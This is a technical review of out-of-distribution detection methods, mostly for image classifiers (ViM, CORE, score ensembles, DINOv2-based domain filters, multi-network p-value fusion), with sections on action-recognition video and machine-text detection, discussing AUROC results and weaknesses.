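1. Shift the features so that the offset b drops out of the formula for the logits.
2. Find the principal subspace, which consists of the D directions that account for most of the squared length of the training features. They set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones.
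3. Take the residual r, the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside this subspace.
4. Turn the length of the residual into a "virtual" logit, α‖r‖, for an extra OOD class. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one. The probability of the extra class shows how OOD the input looks.

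The scaling in step 4 is needed because softmax depends on the size of the logits, so a very small residual would have almost no effect. The resulting ranking is the same as that of a simple difference:

S = log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j) − α‖r‖

The combined score is the energy score minus the residual length multiplied by α, the ratio of the average largest logit to the average residual length. Suppose these averages are 10 and 4, so α is 2.5. A familiar photograph with an energy of 10 and a residual of 4 scores 0. A texture with an energy of 12 and a residual of 8 scores −8, although it would count as more typical than the photograph by energy alone.

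The table gives AUROC for BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that people checked, and ImageNet-O contains photographs selected because they fool detectors.

| OOD data | Average residual length | Energy | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
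| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

ViM does better than either of its parts on all four datasets. The residual is most useful on textures, which have by far the longest residuals. On iNaturalist the residuals are short, and a detector that uses only the softmax output reached an AUROC of 0.93, ahead of ViM. On a transformer pretrained on a larger image collection, ViM's average AUROC was 0.962, against 0.960 for the Mahalanobis detector.

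Later work classifies only ImageNet-O, of these datasets, as near-OOD. On other near data, the residual can make detection worse. In Shin and Kim's tests with a ResNet-50, ViM had a higher AUROC than energy on far data (0.93 against 0.89) but a lower one on near data (0.72 against 0.76).

### CORE: the direction of the residual

ViM uses the length of the residual but not the predicted class. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits the features into a part along the predicted class's row of the weight matrix W and a part at right angles to that row. For each class, it averages the second part over training images to find a typical direction. An input's membership score is the cosine of the angle between its second part and that direction. CORE standardises this score and the energy score, then adds them.

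Suppose the classifier's weight row for "dog" points along the first of three feature directions, and the rest of a dog's feature vector typically points along the second. An ordinary dog has the features (5, 3, 0.5) and an unfamiliar animal has (5, 0.5, 3). Both have the same dog logit, but the cosine between the rest of the feature vector and its typical direction for dogs is 0.99 for the dog and 0.16 for the other animal.

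The table compares average AUROC on near and far datasets.

| Network and training data | Near: energy | Near: ViM | Near: CORE | Far: energy | Far: ViM | Far: CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
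| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

CORE improves on energy for far-OOD data with all five networks. For near-OOD data, it doesn't improve on energy with the two CIFAR-100 networks, and part of its gain with the ImageNet networks comes from ImageNet-O. Without that dataset, the near-OOD gain disappears on ResNet-50, where both scores average 0.75, and shrinks to about 2 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and 5 on Swin-B.

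On OOD data, the measured correlations between CORE's two scores averaged between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the network. This is better evidence that the scores fail almost independently than the argument Yang and colleagues make, which is that the scores come from perpendicular parts of the features. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because perpendicular parts can still vary together from one input to the next. The energy score also uses the logits of all the classes, so the part perpendicular to the predicted class's row can still affect it through the other logits.

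They also describe the sum as an "OR" rule that flags an input if either score is unusual, but a high value on one score can cancel a low value on the other. In their comparison, a soft minimum, which is closer to an "OR" rule, had an average AUROC of 0.838, while the sum had 0.849.

### A signal for near-OOD data

Shin and Kim designed their near-OOD measurement to be added to existing detectors. It uses 16 characteristic directions of the predicted class, which they find by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each feature vector by combining at most 32 of 6,144 directions. They standardise the measurement and add it to the detector's standardised score with a fixed weight of 0.5.

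Adding the signal raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks, but some of those detectors are very weak. On ViT-B/16, it raised GradNorm's AUROC from 0.39 to 0.59, which is still below the 0.74 of MSP alone. For the length-normalised Mahalanobis detector, one of the strongest, near-OOD AUROC rose by 1.2 to 3.5 points on the three main networks. Its far-OOD AUROC changed by between −1.0 and +0.3 points.

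Across all detectors and networks, far-OOD AUROC rose in 321 of 378 cases, and the largest drop was about 1.8 points. Most drops for the transformers were on textures, which the signal detects poorly.

Combining almost any two detectors may help a little, so Shin and Kim also tried adding established detectors in place of the signal. Averaged over the 18 detectors, this raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.7 to 4.9 points, depending on the network, while adding the signal raised it by 3.1 to 7.8. The signal also improved near-OOD AUROC in all 714 cases where they added it to a pair of detectors. These results are good evidence that the signal contains information the other scores lack.

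### Multiplying scores

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) combines more scores. Its method, MME, uses energy, ViM and several distance measures, and clips or rescales the features before computing most of them. It also doubles an input's score if the class the classifier predicts is also the class whose mean features are closest to the input's. On a transformer, the two classes matched for 90% of ImageNet images but for only 43% of texture and iNaturalist images.

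With BiT, MME accepted an average of 27.57% of OOD images at the usual 95% threshold, while the best other detector accepted 33.19% and ViM accepted 46.36%. With a transformer, MME led by only one point (26.14% against 27.14%). All four test datasets (iNaturalist, textures and two collections of scenes) are far-OOD in the grouping used for CORE, so these averages do not measure near-OOD detection. Rakotoarivony also plots results for near and far datasets separately, and MME ranks first on both.

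To justify multiplying scores, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the product of several scores has at least as much separation as the best of them. Separation here is a score's mean on ID data minus its mean on OOD data. But a larger separation does not imply better detection. Suppose a score is always 2 for ID inputs and 1 for OOD inputs, so its AUROC is 1. If we multiply each input's score by 1 or 3, chosen at random with equal probability, the separation doubles from 1 to 2 and the theorem's assumptions hold. However, an ID input can now score 2 while an OOD input scores 3, so the AUROC drops to 0.75.

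### How much do the scores overlap?

Some scores are so similar that combining them is pointless. ODIN, for example, slightly alters the image and rescales the logits before computing softmax confidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a transformer, ODIN and the largest logit accepted the same percentage of images, to two decimal places, on each of the four OOD datasets.

Adding scores together helps less when they are correlated. Suppose two standardised scores each have an AUROC of 0.80 and follow normal distributions with equal spreads. Their sum has an AUROC of 0.88 if they are uncorrelated, 0.84 if their correlation is 0.4, and 0.82 if it is 0.75. The detector NNGuide multiplies energy by similarity to the nearest training features, and Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between these two scores on one network.

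But correlation alone does not predict the gain. CORE improved most over the better of its two parts on the WideResNet, where the parts were most correlated. The parts also performed almost equally well there, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.76, so neither weakened the combination.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) examined redundancy more broadly, using 28 scores and four ways of combining them. The simplest is a majority vote, in which a tie counts as OOD. Two others estimate the probability that an ID input stays below a given level on every score at once. The fourth orders the ID data's score combinations from the centre outwards and flags inputs whose combinations lie too far out.

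With two detectors, the majority vote flags an input if either one does, so it directly tests the either-or rule. The table gives AUROC for the best single score, the best pair under this rule, and the best result from any of the four methods.

| Training data | OOD data | Single score | Pair, either-or | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
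| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The either-or rule improved results on far data by 1.2 to 3.4 points but hardly changed them on near data, probably because near inputs are seldom very unusual on any single score. Larger combinations improved results on near data by up to 4.5 points.

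Novello and colleagues found that using more than four scores did not help and sometimes lowered AUROC. Rakotoarivony similarly found that adding GEN, another score based on the softmax output, to MME raised the share of OOD images that MME accepted from 26.1% to 29.8%.

### Choosing weights with known OOD data

The gains in the last table are probably too optimistic for unknown kinds of data. Novello and colleagues used half of each OOD dataset to choose which scores to combine and the other half for testing, so the chosen scores were tuned to those datasets. The last column also shows only the best of twelve results. When they used substitute OOD images to choose the combinations, many offered a better trade-off between near and far data than any single score. But this produced 9 to 18 candidate combinations, and a user would still have to pick one.

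In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to combine 19 scores. In one test, the network identified 972 groups of vertebrates found in Norway. The near out-of-distribution images showed vertebrates from elsewhere, the middle ones showed other Norwegian organisms, such as plants and insects, and the far ones were ImageNet images without organisms. They set the threshold to reject 1% of correctly classified in-distribution images.

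| OOD data | Caught by softmax confidence | Caught by COOD |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Middle | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Far | 55.3% | 94.6% |

COOD makes a large difference at all three distances, although the near result rests on only 230 images. The forest was trained on other images from the same three OOD collections. Like the oracle that Li and colleagues trained on both ID and OOD features, it therefore shows how much information the scores contain, but not how well COOD would detect a kind of input missing from its training. Softmax confidence with temperature scaling was a better single score than softmax confidence alone, but COOD still beat it by a wide margin.

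Hogeweg and colleagues found that scores which perform poorly alone can be useful to the forest. For example, the average distance among an input's nearest neighbours does not measure how far away the input is, but it helps to interpret that distance. A simple sum of the scores does not allow this kind of interpretation.

Some of the gains in this section don't depend on weights fitted to OOD data. ViM calculates α from training images. CORE weights both scores equally, and its average AUROC stays between 0.841 and 0.849 as energy's share varies from 30% to 70%. Shin and Kim fixed their weight at 0.5 in advance, although 0.25 would have been better on far data for most networks.

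### Five kinds of unfamiliar input

Most benchmarks contain only images of new classes. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD with five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial changes, computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs containing objects from two or more ImageNet classes. Every detector they tested did poorly on at least one.

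They combined between five and eight scores with a Gaussian mixture, a density model made of several normal distributions. Here s is an input's list of scores:

p(s) = Σ_i π_i N(s; μ_i, Σ_i)

The weights π_i sum to one, and each component has its own mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i. The mixture has ten components and was fitted to correctly classified ImageNet images, without OOD data. An input counts as OOD if its p(s) is low, so the mixture can flag an unusual combination of scores even if each score is ordinary by itself. For example, if energy and feature length normally rise together, a high energy with a short feature vector is suspicious. The scores were chosen to limit redundancy by avoiding groups that were highly correlated on ID data.

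The table compares the AUROC of their main mixture for each network with the best single score for each kind of shift. The last row uses the single score with the best average.

| Shift | ViT: single | ViT: mixture | ResNet-50: single | ResNet-50: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.816 | 0.804 |
| Adversarial changes | 0.856 | 0.827 | 0.715 | 0.752 |
| Generated images | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.656 | 0.624 |
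| Corruptions | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.914 | 0.906 |
| Several labels | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.675 | 0.608 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.844 | 0.719 | 0.739 |

The mixture beats the best specialised score in only three of ten cases, but it has the best average on both networks, which is useful when the kind of shift is not known in advance. On the ResNet-50, its average is 1.9 points above that of the best single score. The paper's text gives the advantage as 4.04 points, but that comparison leaves out two better single scores from the paper's own results.

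BROAD's new-class group combines ImageNet-O with two far datasets, so it does not separate near from far data. The mixture was slightly worse than the best single score on this group.

Some of the scores are slow to compute. With a ResNet-50, one mixture took up to 13.9 times as long as classifying the image. A mixture of five faster scores added 19% to 25% to the classification time and did almost as well on average. CORE adds less than a thousandth of a millisecond per image on a graphics card.

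### When one score fails

Adding a useless score to a good one can make detection worse. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.90, and we add pure noise with the same spread. If both follow normal distributions, the AUROC drops to 0.82. If the second score instead has an AUROC of 0.36, so that it tends to rank inputs the wrong way round, the AUROC of the sum drops to 0.74.

Yang and colleagues give ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis score to a kNN score, as a real example. On an ImageNet-trained ViT, the kNN part had an AUROC of 0.36, and ComboOOD averaged 0.71 over eight datasets, compared with 0.80 for MSP alone. But they had calibrated ComboOOD on only about 13 training images per class. With the full training set it reached 0.84, close to CORE's 0.85, so much of this failure came from having too little calibration data.

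A combined detector can still work well when one of its scores fails. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, ComboOOD's Mahalanobis score did no better than guessing at detecting images of house numbers, yet the whole detector had an AUROC of 0.98. The noise from a failed score does little harm if the other score separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs by a wide enough margin.

In the opposite case, ViM accepted plain black images that MSP rejected. Their short feature vectors probably leave short residuals, which ViM treats as a sign of familiar data. Flagging an image whenever either ViM or MSP rejects it would have caught these.

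A Gaussian mixture is less vulnerable to a reversed score, because it can flag unusually high values as well as unusually low ones. One of the Mahalanobis scores in the ViT mixture had an AUROC of 0.26 on images with several labels, but the mixture still reached 0.733.

### Adversarial inputs

Guille-Escuret and colleagues made the adversarial images in BROAD to fool only the classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 without trying to avoid detection. They note, citing Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, that attackers can defeat detectors by adapting the attack to them, but they did not test such an attack on their mixture.

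An attacker who knows the detector can search for one change to an image that satisfies all its scores. Adding scores makes this search harder only if they constrain the image in different ways. CORE and ViM both depend entirely on the features of the last hidden layer. If an attacker can alter a strange image until its features match those of an ordinary dog photograph, no combination of scores computed from those features can tell the two images apart.

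## When must the combined views come from different models or data sources?

Two very different inputs can have the same features even without an attack. If a network f gives x and x′ the same features, a detector can tell them apart only with a second network h for which h(x) ≠ h(x′), or with another source of data.

Partial overlap also limits how many OOD images a detector can reject. Suppose the features of 60% of OOD images have exactly the same distribution as those of ID images. A threshold that rejects 5% of ID images also rejects 5% of this group. The detector therefore accepts at least 57% of all OOD images (95% of 60%), however many scores it combines.

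Sometimes a second network isn't enough because the input lacks the information needed to tell two cases apart. For example, a running engine and a stopped one can look identical in a photograph, so telling them apart requires a sound recording or data from another sensor.

### Two networks with opposite weaknesses

Yang and colleagues used the original DINOv2 "frozen", meaning without further training, and it detected images from other domains far better than their single-domain ResNet-50 classifiers. The Mahalanobis detector had to flag 1.09% of ordinary images with the frozen features, against 25.55% with the classifiers. On unseen classes from the same domain, the frozen network did worse, at 81.21% against 70.12%, though both rates are poor.

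The result on colon slides exaggerates the frozen network's weakness. The Mahalanobis detector had to flag every ordinary slide to catch the unseen tissue types. But in *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues used kNN on frozen DINOv2 features and had to flag only 67.4%, so the features do contain some information about tissue types. The frozen features still did worse on average across ten datasets, where kNN had to flag 79.7% of ordinary images with them and 64.4% with the features of the trained ResNet-50.

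### The domain filter

The domain filter in *Domain Feature Collapse* uses each network for the task it does better:

1. Compute the new image's features with the frozen DINOv2.
2. Measure the distance to the 50th-nearest training image in that feature space.
3. Reject the image if this distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training images stay within.
4. Pass the remaining images to an ordinary detector that uses the trained classifier.

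The table shows the percentage of ordinary images that each detector must flag to catch 95% of the OOD images, without and with the filter. The figures are averages over ten datasets for ResNet-50.

| Detector in the last step | Other domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 25.8 → 2.5 | 64.4 → 64.3 |
| ReAct | 47.7 → 4.1 | 71.9 → 72.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 16.2 → 11.8 | 59.9 → 60.0 |

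The filter nearly solves the problem of other domains for kNN and ReAct but hardly affects the detection of unseen classes. On the colon slides, ReAct's figure fell from 61.2% to 0.7% for other domains and rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.6%, for unseen tissue types.

The small improvement for Mahalanobis is odd. An image that fails the filter should count as OOD whichever detector comes next, so the difference probably comes from how the implementation merges the two stages into one ranking.

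Yang and colleagues argue that averaging the two networks' scores would work less well, because each network would weaken the result on the task the other does better. The filter avoids this by acting only on extreme cases, and it causes few false alarms. If it rejects 1% of ordinary images, the second detector can reject about 4% before the total reaches 5%. With normally distributed scores, a detector that misses 40% of OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate misses 44% at 4%. It would miss 52% at 2.5%, the rate if the two stages split the false alarms equally.

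A few unusual training images can make the filter's threshold far too loose. The rock dataset, which was left out of the averages, includes a photograph of a marble countertop. The dataset's threshold distance was about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon slides. With the filter, kNN still had to flag 52.5% of ordinary rock images to catch the images from other domains, while kNN on the DINOv2 features alone had to flag only 6.6%. The features could therefore separate the two groups, but the threshold was too loose to do so well. The threshold was set to include 99% of the roughly 1,250 training images, so a dozen unusual photographs were enough to determine it. Lowering that share to 98% reduced the proportion of ordinary rock images flagged from 52.5% to 27.9%.

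DINOv2's training data may have included images like those in the tests, which would inflate the filter's results. To check this, Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, which they considered outside that training data. kNN on the frozen features caught 95% of the X-rays while flagging only 0.1% of colon slides.

### Moving the second view into one network

The filter has to run DINOv2 on every new input. Teacher-guided training, the method proposed in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, uses it only while training the classifier:

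1. Compute each training image's features with the frozen DINOv2, called the teacher.
2. Remove the directions in which the class means differ. The remainder describes variation within classes, such as differences in texture or lighting.
3. Train the classifier, called the student, to predict this remainder as well as the class.
4. Discard the teacher after training.

The training loss is

L = L_class + λ[1 − cos(g(z), u)]

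where L_class is the usual classification loss, u is the remainder, and g is a small extra network that predicts u from the student's features z. In the main experiments λ is 1. Suppose the teacher's class means are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and an image has the teacher features (1.2, 0.3, −0.4). Removing the first direction leaves (0, 0.3, −0.4). The student must keep enough information to predict the direction of this vector, even though it doesn't help to identify the class.

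The student never trains on images from other domains, so the method can work only if features that track variation within the training domain also respond to images from outside it. The table shows the percentage of ordinary images flagged before and after adding the teacher, averaged over eight datasets.

| Student and detector | Other domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.55 → 13.94 | 70.12 → 59.07 |
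| ResNet-50, kNN | 34.98 → 22.71 | 70.28 → 68.39 |
| ResNet-50, energy | 52.69 → 41.73 | 73.92 → 67.48 |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 22.30 → 21.46 | 68.30 → 64.17 |
| DINOv2, kNN | 31.87 → 29.99 | 66.94 → 65.99 |
| DINOv2, energy | 47.73 → 38.92 | 70.66 → 65.29 |

With ResNet-50, teacher-guided training closed just under half of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the frozen teacher's 1.09% on other domains. Unlike the filter, it also improved the detection of unseen classes. Results vary by dataset. On satellite images, the Mahalanobis figure for other domains fell from 13.7% to 1.8%.

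The distance-based detectors improved much less on other domains when the student was also a DINOv2. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher then has little to add, because the two networks share an architecture and start from the same weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning had raised the Mahalanobis figure from 1.09% to 22.30%, so the student had lost much of what the teacher still had. The extra task may be easy on training images for a student that starts as a copy of the teacher, and the student may still lose its response to images from other domains. The energy score also improved almost as much with DINOv2 as with ResNet-50.

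Teacher-guided training changed classification accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on four of the eight datasets, but accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and fell by 4.1 on yoga poses. The best λ depends on the detector. On satellite images, the energy score had to flag 10% of ordinary images with λ = 1 and 23% with λ = 1.5. Finding such differences requires OOD images to test on.

### Combining three pretrained networks

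*Beyond the Class Subspace* and *Domain Feature Collapse* use DINOv2 to detect a change of domain, but DINOv2 can miss other changes. *Tippett-minimum Fusion* therefore combines it with CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50.

For each network, the method trains two diffusion models to estimate the density of the network's features, one on the raw features and one on a rescaled version. It converts each density into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a lower density. It flags an image if the smallest p-value is low enough, so a low p-value from one network is sufficient.

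Taking the smallest of several p-values increases false alarms. If three p-values are independent, at least one is below 0.05 for 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of ID images. A cut-off of about 0.017 would bring this back to 5%.

The method makes this correction using held-out ID images. For each network, it takes the smaller of the two p-values and ranks it against the same minimum for the held-out images, which turns it back into an ordinary p-value. It then takes the smallest of these p-values across the three networks and sets the final threshold from held-out ID images too. The paper's formal guarantee assumes the networks are independent, but because the threshold is set from the minima observed on ID images, the false-alarm rate should be about right even if the networks' scores are correlated.

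The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with changes such as blur and noise.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2, density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three, smallest p-value | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
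| DINOv2, kNN | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

Each network's density has at least one clear weakness. The combination of all three is never the best in a column, but its lowest AUROC is 0.942. Removing the network best suited to a column lowers the AUROC there by 0.11 to 0.13, while removing either of the others usually raises it slightly.

The last row complicates the argument for three networks. DINOv2's density model had an AUROC of 0.868 on house numbers, but kNN on the same features reached 0.978. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the density model rather than the features, and a better scoring method could fix it without a second network. On corrupted images, kNN also did much better than the density model but remained well behind ResNet-50. DINOv2's training makes its features insensitive to such corruptions, so a second network is more useful there.

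The paper proves that using the smallest p-value across the networks detects at least as many OOD images as any single network at the same cut-off, because the minimum can't exceed any of the p-values. But the combination also flags more in-distribution images at that cut-off, so the proof doesn't show that it is better at an equal false-alarm rate.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, combining CLIP with DINOv2 and ResNet-50 can be clearly worse than using CLIP alone. On house numbers, CLIP had an AUROC of 0.903 and the combination had 0.806. The loss must come from ID images to which DINOv2 and ResNet-50 give low p-values, since these force a stricter threshold. The paper instead attributes it to the high densities that these two networks assign to house numbers, but the method takes the minimum p-value, so a high density from one network can't cancel a low p-value from CLIP.

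These results provide little evidence about the most distant data, because each network's density already had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on textures and faces with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The paper labels house numbers as near-OOD, although OpenOOD counts them as far for CIFAR-10.

One can partly predict each network's strengths without OOD data. In the paper, the drop in density after blurring ID images and adding noise ranked the six density models in the same order as their AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10. But six models from three networks are a small sample, and the test corruptions also include blur and noise.

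### Video, motion and sound

Recordings of human actions can provide views from more than one sensor. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from five datasets with over 85,000 video clips. Its detectors use the video frames, optical flow (the motion between frames) and, in some tests, the sound. The near-OOD clips show held-out actions from the same dataset. The far-OOD clips come from other datasets, with any shared actions removed, so they also differ in setting.

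Separate classifiers for video and motion tend to agree on familiar actions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the classes are running, jumping and climbing. If the video classifier gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the motion classifier gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the absolute differences add up to 1.4, out of a possible 2. On the HMDB51 dataset, Dong and colleagues measured an average total of 0.63 for in-distribution clips and 1.42 for out-of-distribution clips.

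They then trained the classifiers to agree on the correct class but disagree about the others, and added artificial outliers made by mixing the features of different classes. On far-OOD data for HMDB51, these changes reduced the share of OOD clips that ViM accepted at the usual 95% threshold from 16.7% to 11.8%. For Kinetics-600, a larger and more varied dataset, the share was still 54.5%, down from 61.4%.

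Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, found that disagreement between separate classifiers for each data type is a weak signal on its own. They instead compared these classifiers with one that uses all the data types together. For each class, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the combined classifier's logit from the separate classifiers' logits. If the formula for running is 0.6 times the video logit plus 0.5 times the motion logit, then logits of 10 and 8 predict a combined logit of 10. These predictions are very accurate on ID clips, so a large gap between the predicted and actual class probabilities suggests an OOD clip.

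The full detector adds the combined classifier's logits and a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the directions in which the joint features normally vary least. For Kinetics-600, it accepted an average of 39.7% of far-OOD clips, compared with 45.9% for the next-best method.

The new signal contributed little to this improvement in the one far-OOD test where Doorenbos and colleagues removed each part in turn. The detector accepted 41.6% of OOD clips with all three parts and 41.7% without the new signal. The distance and the logits already use both data types, so they may capture most of the information in the new signal.

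Another test used kitchen recordings as the ID data and Kinetics clips as far-OOD data. The table shows what each data type contributed.

| Data used | OOD clips accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48.5% | 0.867 |
| Motion | 28.9% | 0.934 |
| Video | 15.4% | 0.970 |
| Video and motion | 12.8% | 0.972 |
| Video, motion and sound | 10.8% | 0.980 |

Sound is by far the weakest view alone, but adding it to the video frames and motion still removes about a sixth of the remaining errors. Software calculates motion from the frames, so those two views represent the same data, while sound comes from a separate sensor.

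More data types don't guarantee better near-OOD detection. When the OOD clips showed withheld kitchen actions, the three-part detector had an AUROC of 0.655, while a detector based on the combined classifier's output alone reached 0.733.

### Three views of a text

A single document can also provide several views if different models analyse it. Khan and Andrews (2026), in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, used three views to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text:

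- **Style:** a network trained to represent writing style regardless of topic. The detector measures how far a text lies from the average human text and the average machine text.
- **Probability:** two scores that measure how predictable the words are to Falcon-7B, a language model.
- **Structure:** eight simple statistics, such as the numbers of words and sentences.

Each view has its own Gaussian process, which predicts a mean m and a variance v. The probability that a machine wrote the text is

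p = Φ(m / √(1 + v))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With m = 2 and v = 0.25, p is 96%. If v rises to 15, p drops to 69%. High variance thus moves the answer towards 50% instead of leaving a confident error. A logistic regression then combines the three probabilities. In the main experiments, the whole system had only 32 human and 32 machine texts to learn from.

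To test the detector on far-OOD inputs, Khan and Andrews trained it on English news and gave it Arabic news, some written by people and some by machines. The variance in the style view rose significantly. This is the desired response, since a detector trained only on English should give uncertain predictions for Arabic articles. But the test covers only the style view and sets no threshold, so it doesn't show how many Arabic articles the whole system would flag.

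Combining the views helped considerably with the main task of separating human from machine text. On the RAID benchmark, AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates of at most 1% was 0.773 for probability alone, 0.685 for style, 0.663 for structure, and 0.884 for all three together. These scores are only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

The combined system did not score highest in every comparison. When a person had started a text and a machine had continued it, the system scored 0.612 by the same measure. Fast-DetectGPT, an existing detector whose score is one of the two inputs to the probability view, scored 0.684 on its own.

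### Why similar networks add less

Training several copies of the same classifier produces several sets of features, but these often lack the same information. In the single-domain experiments, ResNet-50 and DINOv2 started from very different weights, but after training on the same data, both were poor at detecting images from other domains. If keeping information about the setting doesn't lower the training loss, all the networks trained this way may discard it.

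An ensemble mainly averages out errors that differ between its members. If M scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.92, this stays above 0.95 however many scores one adds, but with ρ = 0.3, three scores reduce it to 0.73.

Both correlations are realistic. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion*, scores from two versions of the same network's features had a correlation of about 0.92 on ID images, while scores from different networks had correlations between 0.17 and 0.39. Two versions of one network's features are more alike than two separately trained networks, so the correlation for a normal ensemble is probably somewhere in between. Training that keeps the members diverse can help, as it did for the anchored ensemble on hospital records.

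### Computing costs and false alarms

The domain filter needs a second network and a search through stored features. For the kidney dataset, it stores 384 features for each of 108,060 training images, which takes about 166 megabytes at four bytes per number.

The six density models in the three-network method have 285 million parameters in total, not counting the networks themselves. A single density model for all the features needed 647 million parameters and did worse on house numbers and CIFAR-100. The text detector must run a seven-billion-parameter language model on every document. Teacher-guided training adds no computation when the classifier is used, but it leaves many more errors on other domains than running the teacher itself.

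The domain filter also causes false alarms. Yang and colleagues expect it to reject about 1% of ordinary images, even if the second detector accepts them all. In a laboratory that processes 10,000 slides a day, a person would have to check about 100 extra slides.
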